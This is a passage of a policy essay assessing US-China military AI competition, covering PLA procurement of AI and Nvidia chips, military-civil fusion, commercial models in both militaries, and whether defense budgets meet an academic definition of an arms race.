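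Satellites eventually settled the argument over Soviet missiles by letting American analysts count launch sites. Analysts can't count military AI software this way, and the nearest substitute is procurement records, which Beijing can take offline at any time.

### What the PLA has been buying since 2023

The records from 2023 and 2024 show a much broader effort than those from 2020. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in those two years. Units asked for tools to find American ships and submarines, disrupt satellites, produce deepfakes and help commanders choose targets. One unit wanted a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

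Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues took this as a sign of experimentation, which is less alarming than a finished arsenal but is also how one would expect a military to learn a new technology. The researchers thought the PLA was especially keen on decision-support software because it hoped to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps.

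A request shows only what the military wants to buy, but many requests led to contracts. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* identified 2,857 AI-related contract awards to 1,560 organizations in the same two years, or about 119 awards a month, compared with 43 a month in the 2020 data. Some of the increase is probably real, but the studies used different methods to decide what counts as AI, so the figures don't show that Chinese purchases nearly tripled.

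The newer evidence is also harder to check than the contract data from the 2021 study, which is public. The requests are no longer available online, and Probasco and colleagues considered individual documents too sensitive to cite. They offer to answer questions about their sources, but an outside reader cannot look up the request for 80 airborne assets to see whether they read it correctly.

American spending has also grown, and its figures are just as easy to misuse. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) found that federal agencies' commitments to AI contracts rose from $261 million to $675 million between 2022 and 2024, while the contracts' potential value rose from $355 million to $4.6 billion. By 2026 the Pentagon's contracts alone had a potential value of $90.7 billion, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (2026). That is the most the department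 could eventually pay, and treating it as America's annual budget for military AI would repeat the mistake Americans made with Jamieson's $70 billion.

### Drone swarms

China has publicly demonstrated drone swarms for years. In 2017 China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together, and in 2020 it released video of a truck that launched small attack drones from tubes. The Record's *China's PLA has made 'extraordinary progress' in procuring AI for combat* described PLA contracts for clusters of drones that aircraft could release in flight. The United States has run similar trials, according to the Wall Street Journal article featured in CSET's *China, U.S. Test Intelligent Drone Swarms in Race for Military AI Dominance*.

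At a military parade in September 2025, the PLA prominently displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and combat aircraft meant to fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The display is decent evidence that China is funding and manufacturing uncrewed weapons, but it provides little information about their software.

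Flight tests are better evidence, but they can also mislead. Hundreds of drones can fly in formation at a light show because each follows a preprogrammed path. A swarm that is useful in war has to reassign tasks when some of its drones are shot down, keep operating when the enemy jams its radios, and recognize targets that are trying to hide. No public footage has shown a Chinese or American swarm doing all this against a capable opponent. The US Replicator program's trouble finding software to coordinate different drones suggests that the problem is hard for everyone.

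Even a simple swarm might overwhelm a ship's defenses by sheer numbers, and China can make more small drones than any other country.

### The search for Nvidia chips

The clearest evidence of both China's ambition and its weakness concerns computer chips. AI models need specialized processors, and the American company Nvidia designs the most sought-after ones. The United States has restricted their export to China since 2022. CSET's *Silicon Twist* cites earlier CSET research, which found that Chinese leaders worried that relying on foreign chips left China strategically vulnerable.

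The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to monitor the security effects of trade with China, published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on November 18. According to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), the commissioners found that the PLA was trying to get around the export controls to obtain advanced chips for intelligentized warfare, because Chinese processors still lagged behind American ones. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026) reported that the commissioners called China's shortfall in computing power "considerable" and attributed it mainly to the controls. They wrote that Chinese industry had yet to overcome bottlenecks in making processors and memory, in the machines that produce them, and in the software that programmers use to run AI on Nvidia's chips. Procurement records from 2019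 to 2025 showed PLA-linked organizations repeatedly seeking Nvidia's best products for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development.

McFaul and Bresnick also drew on similar records in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They cited a PLA laboratory that asked in May 2025 for sixteen H100 chips, which Washington does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. The laboratory wanted them for research on radar and infrared signatures using Chinese language models. In 2024 another unit tried to rent time on a supercomputer and required the supplier to have Nvidia processors.

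John Costello of WireScreen, a company that sells information about Chinese businesses, found that military buyers were relying more on middlemen and shell companies. He also found records in which sellers had hidden American chips inside servers they described as Chinese. The A100, which the United States banned from export to China in October 2022, appeared in 177 records, more than any other model, according to WireScreen. The records go back to 2019, so some of the 177 may be from before the ban. The same analysis found failed tenders and shortages, so the controls made the chips harder to get but did not cut off the supply.

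Nvidia disputes that these purchases matter much. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips for security reasons. A company spokesman argued that an advanced AI system uses at least 100,000 chips and that the quantities in the records are minuscule by comparison, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. The spokesman has a point about training the largest models, which the PLA could not do with sixteen chips, but a laboratory needs far fewer to run an existing model or simulate how a missile looks on radar. The small orders suggest that the PLA is mostly not trying to train giant models, at least through public tenders.

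The PLA's use of shell companies to buy foreign chips, even as its government urges everyone to buy Chinese, suggests that it is not content with Chinese ones. But some of the demand may only reflect engineers' reluctance to rewrite programs they wrote for Nvidia's chips. McFaul and Bresnick noted that many of the PLA's requests require Chinese technology, and that they could not tell how many American chips the PLA actually uses. A chip shortage would also slow work on large language models far more than work on a drone that recognizes ships with a small program.

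The national totals can mislead for a similar reason. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* put the number of AI chips at 14.3 million in the United States and 4.6 million in China, but argued that China does not need to match the American total if it can gather enough chips in one place for its best laboratory. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to the PLA, which could presumably claim priority over any Chinese company.

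Nearly everyone in this debate has something at stake. Nvidia wants to sell chips, and McFaul and Bresnick were arguing for tighter controls as Congress prepared to discuss them. Supporters of controls have to argue both that the PLA badly wants American chips and that it suffers without them. The evidence supports both claims reasonably well, but the second fits poorly with any suggestion that China is about to take the lead in military AI.

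### Then and now

The Pentagon's most recent public assessment, its December 2025 report on the PLA, is more measured than Chaillan's 2021 claim that the contest was a "done deal." Its analysts wrote that China had continued to invest in AI for uncrewed systems, intelligence, decision-making, cyber operations and information campaigns. According to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*, they also judged that China was still developing the concepts and capabilities it would need for intelligentized warfare. If China had already won in 2021, it should have been further along by the end of 2025.

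It would be equally wrong to dismiss the threat in 2026 because of the mistakes of 2018 to 2021. Those mistakes were mostly about how much China had already achieved, and claims that were exaggerated then could become true later. Since 2023 the PLA has issued thousands of requests for AI, given contracts to more than a thousand suppliers and begun to experiment with the best Chinese language models. As of late 2026, there is good evidence that the PLA is seriously trying to build AI into most of its work, but no public evidence that it has overtaken the American military.

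The largest gap in the evidence is that no study so far has measured whether a Chinese AI system works in warlike conditions. The studies have measured money, contracts, requests or opinions. In March 2026 an unnamed official told the Taipei Times (2026) that recent conflicts had exposed a stark difference between the reputation of Chinese military equipment and its performance, which had shocked the PLA's leaders. The official also said that purges of senior officers were disrupting the modernization of equipment. These remarks come from a single anonymous source and were about weapons in general, not AI. Still, they suggest that buying a system is easier than making it work in war, and that the PLA's leaders may not know how good their AI is either.

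## How far commercial AI strength counts as military strength

Much of the evidence that American officials, candidates and commentators cited about Chinese military AI concerned the Chinese economy, including research papers, patents, investment and, later, chatbot test scores. Critics say this confuses commercial AI with military power, an objection that applies even if every figure is correct.

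*Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) opens with a remark by Andrew Yang, then running for president. Yang said in a Democratic debate that the United States was potentially losing the AI arms race to China, citing Beijing's research spending and access to data. But records of what people buy and where they drive mostly help companies, and they don't train software to recognize an American destroyer on radar.

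The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* gave a more careful warning that China might overtake the United States in applying AI as well as inventing it. Applying AI is closer to what matters in a war, but it includes uses in banks and hospitals as well as in armies.

### From a commercial model to a military tool

A company's model is of no use to a military until several other things have happened.

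| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The military obtains the model and permission to use it | The developer refuses, or licensing rules shut it out of defense work |
| Data | Specialists adapt the model using military records and sensor readings | The records are on paper, too secret to share, or unlike wartime conditions |
| Secure computing | The model runs on networks with no link to the internet | Security approval takes a year, or the network has too few chips |
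| Integration | Engineers connect it to sensors, radios and command software | Older systems cannot exchange data with it, or jamming cuts the links |
| Training | Troops practice with it and change how they work | Units keep their old procedures and use it only to write reports |
| Trust | Commanders learn when to rely on it | They ignore good advice or follow bad advice |

Failure at one step can make success at all the others useless. If a model had an independent 80 percent chance of getting through each of the six steps, it would have only about a 26 percent chance of getting through all of them. A rival's commercial success mainly helps with the first step, though it may help a little with the rest, since a country with many AI engineers has more people who could do the work.

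The military value of commercial AI strength depends on the task. Summarizing personnel files, for example, requires little integration with military systems, and hacking does not require radar data.

### One name for many technologies

Justin Sherman, then a fellow at the think tank New America, argued in 2019 that "AI" was a catch-all term for very different technologies, according to HSToday's summary of his essay. If so, a lead in one of them is weak evidence of a lead in another. The Pentagon's Nand Mulchandani made the same distinction in 2020, when he said China led in facial recognition but not in national security uses.

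Sherman added in Nextgov's *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'* (2019) that the two countries' industries were hard to separate. Chinese companies had invested billions of dollars in American AI firms, American companies depended on Chinese manufacturing, and researchers from both countries wrote papers together. Joint work therefore appeared in national totals as the work of one country.

Sherman also cited R. David Edelman of MIT, who thought it might be impossible for export rules to distinguish military from civilian AI. This complicates the critique, but it doesn't excuse the Pentagon for failing to separate the two when it describes the PLA's present strength. Regulators have to guess what a buyer will do with a product later, whereas an analyst of present strength is making a claim about which systems exist now.

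Pascal and Hwang described machine learning as a toolbox that can do anything from recognizing objects to composing symphonies, so they found it unclear what being ahead as a nation would mean. They denied that AI was a strategic weapon, and expected it to bring only incremental improvements to existing platforms, drones and battlefield awareness for the foreseeable future. They still wanted the United States to outpace its rivals in military AI, but opposed letting military uses dominate American AI policy.

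### How slowly China spreads technology

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has questioned the use of inventions to measure national power at all. In *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024), he distinguished a country's capacity to innovate from its capacity to diffuse, or spread new technology through the economy. Most assessments of China look at innovation, but *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) argues that diffusion deserves more weight.

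The distinction matters most for general-purpose technologies, because their benefits come from thousands of uses rather than a single breakthrough. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding gave three reasons to expect China to adopt AI slowly: its businesses had made limited use of earlier information technology, regulation hindered adoption, and skilled workers were scarce.

The argument applies to the PLA only indirectly. Ding (2023) studied how countries use science and technology to gain influence through the economy, and acknowledged in testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the argument had less bearing on other routes to influence. An army is a single organization, so its leaders can order units to adopt a system, whereas nobody can order a million small factories to use one well. A shortage of engineers would hurt both, but probably the army more,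 because companies pay better.

China has also been trying to close the gap. According to China Innovation Watch (2026), 602 million people in China used generative AI in December 2025, or 42.8 percent of the population, compared with 54.6 percent in the United States. Data from the market research firm IDC, cited by China's economic planning agency, put the share of Chinese industry using AI at 47.5 percent, up from 9.6 percent a year earlier. Factories are unlikely to have changed that much in one year, and some of the rise probably comes from firms that have only tried the technology.

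China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for 70 percent penetration of AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, according to Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026). These targets make Ding's argument less comfortable for Americans than it was in 2023, because the same reasoning would count in China's favor if it learned to spread AI quickly.

### Military-civil fusion in practice

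American officials answered the critique by saying that China's government had abolished the line between civilian and military technology, which would mean that the PLA had access to anything a Chinese company had. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said in January 2020 that Chinese law required companies and researchers to share technology with the military. Vice President Mike Pence said much the same.

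Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai examined these claims in CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) and could find no such law. The investor Peter Thiel had cited a recent amendment to China's constitution, but the change was apparently to the Communist Party's constitution, and it only included fusion in a list of strategies for Party members to carry out. China's legislature had been considering a law to promote fusion since 2012 but had not passed one by 2020. Chinese experts complained that the lack of a law was holding fusion back.

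Kania and Laskai accepted that the Party could force a company to hand over a particular invention, with or without a law. They doubted that force could produce years of willing cooperation on complicated weapons. Companies could resist even simple demands, as the ride-hailing company Didi did by printing user data on paper when regulators asked for it.

Figures on military-civil fusion suggested that it was mostly an aspiration. Chinese experts estimated that 2 percent of private high-tech companies did defense work in 2019, up from less than 1 percent in 2010, and mainly in auxiliary roles. Companies with foreign investors could not get the licenses they needed to take part fully, which shut out many of the best-known companies. Investment funds for fusion had announced more than $68.5 billion, but some apparently left money unspent or overstated how much they had raised.

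They read Xi Jinping's close attention to fusion as a sign of weakness, because leaders don't keep relaunching a policy that works. They also noted that Chinese scholars use the same term for links between American industry and the US military, and that many Chinese experts thought the United States had the highest level of fusion in the world.

Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, called fusion a consequential part of Beijing's strategy and thought it might be especially effective in new fields such as AI. The 2021 paper mentions a joint laboratory where the search company Baidu and a state defense group reportedly worked on AI for command and control.

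Later contract data supports that judgment. Of the 338 organizations that won at least two of the PLA's AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024, CSET classified almost three-quarters as nontraditional vendors, meaning companies that reported no state ownership. Most of these vendors were founded after 2010. State-owned companies and defense research institutes still made up 11 of the top 15 vendors, and some of the apparently private companies probably have state ties they don't publicize.

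The two figures are compatible because 2 percent is the share of private companies that sell to the military, while three-quarters is the share of the military's repeat AI suppliers that appear to be private. The PLA can buy from hundreds of young companies even though nearly all of China's technology industry has nothing to do with it. It is therefore wrong to say that every Chinese company works for the PLA or, increasingly, that the PLA cannot reach private industry.

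### When a rival cannot tell the difference

In the Oxford thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) partly defends the officials. Kot argues that how easily one government can tell another's civilian technology from its military technology depends on politics as well as engineering. It is harder when companies are subordinate to the state, and harder still when civilian and military industries are closely connected. China has moved toward both conditions under Xi.

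According to Kot, Washington used to approve many exports to civilian buyers in China and refuse those that would directly help the PLA. As officials lost confidence that they could tell civilian buyers from military ones, they moved toward restrictions on the whole country, most visibly in the chip controls of October 2022. Kot warns that a single case can't prove the theory.

The theory explains why a cautious official might refuse to sell a chip that could end up in a military laboratory, but it does not make the chip's buyer evidence of PLA strength. Chinese officials can also apply the theory to the United States. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) describes a trend toward "patriotic tech", in which companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Alphabet seek defense contracts and present their work as support for the government. Chinese analysts now have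 more reason than in 2019 to treat American chatbot companies as part of the American military.

### The "Manhattan Project" proposal

In November 2024, the top recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or surpasses people at every mental task. This was when the commercial and military contests merged most completely, because the commission used a wartime effort to build a bomb as the model for developing a technology that companies selling chatbots and cloud services were closest to achieving.

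One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI, and Reuters printed the claim without challenge. The journalist Garrison Lovely checked the report the day it came out and found nothing in it to support him. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete, Lovely wrote that the report had 793 pages and 344 endnotes but mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages that recommended racing to build it.

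Lovely also found technical mistakes. The commissioners referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described OpenAI, a company, as a model. These errors cast doubt on the commissioners' expertise but have no bearing on what China was doing. The missing evidence is a more serious fault. Even China's 2017 plan does not describe a crash program for AGI.

Lovely did not rule out that China had such a program. The commissioners may have seen secret evidence, and some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, openly say they are aiming for AGI. But a company's ambition is not a state military project, and the commissioners were asking for a very large response to something they had not shown to exist.

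Later evidence on Chinese policy mostly supports Lovely's view. Gong Ke, a Chinese professor, told a Davos panel in January 2026 that the AI Plus plan stresses adoption and does not mention AGI, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*. The commission's own staff came to a similar view in *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), which found that most Chinese laboratories publish their models and charge little for them, so that wide use leads to improvements and then to wider use. This is a serious industrial strategy, but it is very different from the Manhattan Project.

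In a comment that Lovely reprinted, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asked what Washington would do with a one-year lead in AGI. The possibilities Gwern listed included massive hacking, air strikes, licensing the technology to China, and simply enjoying the economic growth. Having the lead would not determine which of these Washington chose. The commissioners had proposed a way to get the technology, but their recommendation, at least, did not explain how it would become military power.

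Companies that sell AI had reason to encourage the confusion between commercial and military strength, because they benefit when commercial competition looks like a war. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of the AI company Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

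### Commercial models in both militaries

By 2026 both militaries were using or trying to use the same kind of models that companies sell to the public. Commercial models now run on the Pentagon's classified networks, although one developer, Anthropic, has fallen out with the department over which uses it must allow.

Commercial models are slow to reach the military. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, writes that approval for national security networks can take more than 12 months. Reports suggested that American planners used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model about 20 months old, to prepare the 2026 operations against Iran. This is good evidence for both sides of the argument, because a commercial model was used in a war, but only after its maker had released several better ones.

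On the Chinese side, the fullest account comes from a joint investigation that two House committees published on November 20, 2026. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), its main subject was American companies' use of Chinese models. But the investigators also went through PLA procurement records, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes in some detail:

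- In October 2024 the PLA wanted models from the Beijing developer Zhipu for a military office network.
- In January 2026 it sought servers for a command information system that would support work with both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.
- In May a project required four families of Chinese models to run on an internal network without internet access, to write software and build AI agents.
- In July one notice asked for DeepSeek in a cyber range, where personnel practice attacks and defense, and another for DeepSeek or Qwen to help with medical records.

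Interest seems to have broadened. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding a dozen PLA tenders that year for DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen (story carried by the Taipei Times). These numbers are still small compared with the roughly 25,000 notices the PLA's procurement platform posts each day, according to *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025).

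The committees reported no live operation that used DeepSeek, and repeated requests may make progress look greater than it is. The July notice asked for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", and McFaul and Bresnick found the same phrases in a March 2025 notice from a unit in Anhui province. The later notice could reflect a new project, a copied specification, or another attempt to buy something that was not delivered the first time.

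The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They inferred with "moderate confidence" that the unit had a line of communication to Zhipu, but according to IANS they did not describe the conversations. The visits could fit either a sales meeting or a secret partnership. Such contact was not new. Kania and Laskai noted in 2021 that Huawei had done research with a PLA university and that Baidu had helped organize an AI contest for a military equipment department.

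The visits are a different kind of evidence from the DeepSeek and Qwen requests, because those models are open-weight, so anybody can download the trained model and run it on their own machines. Airbnb told the House investigators that it runs a customized version of Qwen for customer support and has never paid a Chinese developer. The PLA can do the same without the developer's help or knowledge, so its use of DeepSeek does not show that military-civil fusion is working.

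American models are available in this way too. Recorded Future (2025) judged it very likely that the PLA and Chinese defense companies had built intelligence tools with models from Meta and OpenAI as well as from Chinese developers. Some American commercial strength thus helps the Chinese military, so comparing the two countries' companies is a flawed way to compare their armed forces.

### The model gap in months

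The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months rather than years. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI put the lag of open-weight models in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

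These figures measure how long ago an American company released a model that scored about as well. They leave out the stronger models that American laboratories have built but not released, so the gap between the two countries' best systems may be wider. They also don't account for how many copies of a model each side can run. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says that Chinese practitioners considered Huawei's AI chips roughly two generations behind the leading international ones. A PLA unit that must use domestic chips on a closed network may have to settle for a smaller model or fewer users.

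For troops, the time it takes to field a model can matter more than the gap between American and Chinese laboratories. If Chinese models were three months behind and the Pentagon took 12 months to approve a new one, the PLA would have the more advanced model in use if it fielded its own in less than nine months. If the Pentagon met Hegseth's target of 30 days, the PLA could not get ahead even if it fielded Chinese models on the day of release.

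This supports the Pentagon's case for speeding up approvals, at least for uses where a newer model is clearly better. It gives little support to the idea that a small gap between laboratories means near-equal armies. Nobody outside China knows how long the PLA takes. Graylin writes that Chinese government agencies have far fewer testing delays and that the government reviews models before their public release, but gives no figures. That review largely covers what a chatbot may tell the public, so it would not show whether the model can coordinate drones under fire.

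### Where the critique has weakened

In 2019 it was reasonable to doubt that the PLA could get the best Chinese AI, because private companies had little reason to work for it and rules kept many of them out. Neither obstacle stops the PLA from downloading a free model, so the critique is now much weaker on access.

It has also weakened in cyber operations, where commercial models need the fewest changes. Hackers mostly attack the same software that businesses use, so they need little military data, and they can usually tell within minutes whether an attack has worked. In the foreword to the November report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China committees described an American developer's test of Zhipu's newest open-weight model. The model could build complete cyber exploits by itself, about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general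 release five months earlier.

The chairmen concluded that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind. Their example implies a lag of about five months, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate, so the change is in what a model five months behind can do. Pascal and Hwang's forecast of incremental improvement has held up poorly in hacking. A good score on a hacking test is now fair evidence of what a competent military cyber unit could do with the model, though the unit would still have to get into a defended network.

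For targeting, command and drones, the critique is still largely right. Cheung and Lau found that Chinese military researchers had many of the expected doubts about the later steps. Experts at a PLA artillery and air defense academy thought DeepSeek's large R1 model was too big for small autonomous platforms. The more compact V3 reasoned less well and sometimes produced dangerous tactical suggestions, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Defense research institutes complained of uneven response times, results they could not reproduce on a strained network, and tests too small to be reliable. A better chatbot score would not fix any of these problems, and there is no public evidence that the PLA has solved them.

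## Whether the competition is an arms race

Officials who talk about an AI arms race usually mean that the United States and China are competing hard over the technology. Scholars of international security tend to reserve the term for a rivalry in which both sides' military spending grows unusually fast because each is reacting to the other. By that definition, the two countries were not in an AI arms race in 2021 and, judging by spending figures, still did not appear to be in one by December 2026. American spending could change, though, because the Trump administration has asked Congress for a far larger military budget.

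### Wallace's definition

The political scientist Michael Wallace set out a strict definition in a 1979 article, and Paul Scharre of CNAS later applied it to AI. According to Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Wallace required several things at once:

- Two or more countries' military outlays grow abnormally fast at the same time.
- The growth comes from the military rivalry itself and not from unrelated domestic causes.
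- The countries' foreign and defense policies depend heavily on each other.
- Their capabilities are roughly comparable.

Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25 percent. A budget doubles in about 14 years at 5 percent annual growth and in about three years at 25 percent.

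Other scholars set a different threshold or give no number, but Scharre found that most also look for unusually rapid growth in spending or forces. The standard examples are the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear buildup of the Cold War. Under Wallace's definition, a state that modernizes its forces at an ordinary pace is not in an arms race, even if it has a particular rival in mind. Evidence that the Pentagon buys AI because of the PLA is therefore not enough to establish that the two countries are in an arms race.

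### Whether AI is a weapon

In 2019 Heather Roff, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued that a technological competition that runs through every sector of several economies "is not really an arms race" (quoted in Mecklin, *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*). Roff also warned that governments that think of the competition in military terms may adopt policies that make actual conflict more likely.

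Scharre cited Roff and said more bluntly that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, agreed, and added that nobody can tell who is ahead by counting, as governments once did with battleships and warheads. There are so many statistics on AI, and so little agreement about which ones matter, that people can support almost any story by choosing them carefully.

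These are good reasons not to call the whole competition over AI an arms race, but they don't rule out an arms race in weapons that use AI. The naval rivalry between Britain and Germany was an arms race even though steam turbines drove ocean liners as well as battleships. Similarly, if the United States and China were rapidly buying armed drones to outdo each other, it would make little difference that the drones' software had civilian uses.

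Critics can reject the arms-race label and still see a danger. The cyber scholar Chris Demchak, writing in the same 2019 issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists as Roff, agreed that AI had not started a new arms race, but thought it might greatly accelerate an existing competition in which China's rise could disrupt the global order.

### Scharre's test

Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met Wallace's conditions on comparable capabilities and interdependent policies. AI failed the test on spending. An outside estimate put the Pentagon's AI-related research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion.

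Wallace's question is about how fast spending grows, while this figure measures the share that one technology takes. But the share does limit how much AI could have affected the total. If the rest of a $700 billion budget had grown at the normal 5 percent, AI spending would have had to rise from $5 billion to about $40 billion in a single year to push overall growth above 10 percent. AI spending was not rising nearly that fast, so Scharre's conclusion was sound for 2021.

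### The test with current figures

The closest recent equivalent is the Pentagon's budget request for autonomy. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* reported that officials had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026 and wanted $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" in fiscal 2027. The 2027 figure overstates spending on AI because it includes aircraft and supply equipment as well as software, and it covers much more than the research money Scharre looked at.

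The whole request came to $1.5 trillion, which was 42 percent more than the 2026 budget according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That implies a 2026 budget of about $1,056 billion. The arithmetic is then:

- **Growth in autonomy:** 53.6 ÷ 13.4 = 4, a fourfold rise.
- **Share of the total:** from 13.4 ÷ 1,056, or 1.3 percent, to 53.6 ÷ 1,500, or 3.6 percent.
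- **Contribution to overall growth:** (53.6 − 13.4) ÷ 1,056, or 3.8 percentage points out of 42.

Spending on autonomy had thus become large enough to matter. The 3.8 points it added would take a budget growing at the normal 5 percent most of the way to Wallace's threshold. Even without autonomy, though, the request would have grown by about 39 percent. If Congress approved the full amount, US military spending would grow at the pace of an arms race, but most of the increase would go to things other than AI.

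### The 24,000 percent rise

In the same request, the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion in fiscal 2027 for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over the Replicator drone initiative. The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, so this would be an increase of 24,070 percent.

The calculation is correct, but it mainly reflects how little money the office started with. Officials had set it up only in 2025, while the Pentagon was seeking billions for autonomous systems elsewhere. Jules Hurst, the department's acting comptroller, told reporters that the military services would help carry out many of the programs, so the office was partly a channel for money that others would help spend. The fourfold rise in autonomy funding is a better measure of the change across the department, though the two categories it compares may not match.

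Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* reports that only $1 billion of the office's request was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, a separate budget measure that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The $1 billion alone would have been a little more than four times the office's 2026 funding.

Hurst said the department had used reconciliation partly for one-time increases and fast-changing technology. Breaking Defense noted that later reconciliation bills were unlikely to pass and that the request might be a one-year surge. Britain and Germany, by contrast, kept building battleships for years.

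### What Congress has done

Congress has not approved the $1.5 trillion. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee released a defense bill of about $1 trillion, including $1 billion for the drone office (Insinna, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*, 2026). The committee passed it 34 to 27 later that month (Ripon Advance, *House appropriators pass Calvert’s FY 2027 defense spending bill*, 2026).

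Senate appropriators were somewhat more generous in their mid-November draft, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026). The committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for the office. If the $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, the office would get about 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted. Other parts of these bills include some autonomous aircraft, so Congress may be supporting autonomy more than this office's figures suggest.

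The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the administration for putting core priorities into one-time funding. The committee wanted steady annual increases, arguing that companies won't expand production for a single payment. It also reported that the Pentagon had committed only half of the money from the previous reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it. This matters for Wallace's test, which concerns outlays, because actual spending in a year may be much smaller than a huge budget request suggests.

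By late November, the remaining route to the full amount, budget reconciliation, looked less likely to work. Brest (2026), in *Pentagon needs to 'rethink the budget proposal' following elections*, judged the request increasingly unlikely to succeed after Democrats won both chambers in the midterms. Beinart (2026), in *Coons*, reported that Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the defense appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was out of time for reconciliation and the final figure would probably be closer to $1 trillion. On December 5, six days before government funding was due to expire, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for "a bare minimum" of $1.5 trillion, according to Al-Monitor's *US defense chief presses for massive Pentagon spending boost* (2026).

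How fast the American defense budget is growing depends heavily on which figures one compares. Al-Monitor reported that Congress approved $901 billion for 2026. Bloomberg Government's percentage implies a larger 2026 figure, which evidently includes one-time money.

| Comparison | 2026 | 2027 | Growth before inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full request against 2026 with one-time money | $1,056 billion | $1,500 billion | 42 percent |
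| Full request against 2026 without it | $901 billion | $1,500 billion | 66 percent |
| Coons's forecast against 2026 with one-time money | $1,056 billion | about $1,000 billion | −5 percent |
| Coons's forecast against 2026 without it | $901 billion | about $1,000 billion | 11 percent |

At 3 percent inflation, the 11 percent rise in the last row would be about 8 percent in real terms, which is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold. The comparison that includes one-time money shows a fall. If Coons's forecast is right, the United States would not meet the test in 2027 on either comparison.

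### China's spending

Wallace's definition requires both rivals to be increasing their spending abnormally fast. For China, the test has to rely on estimates of total military spending.

Beijing announced a 2026 defense budget of 1.91 trillion yuan ($276.7 billion), up 7 percent before inflation, according to CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated actual spending at $335.5 billion in 2025, 5.5 percent more than its 2024 estimate of about $318 billion, cited in CSIS's *China's Military in 10 Charts*. Exchange rates and revisions can easily change such a growth rate by a percentage point or two.

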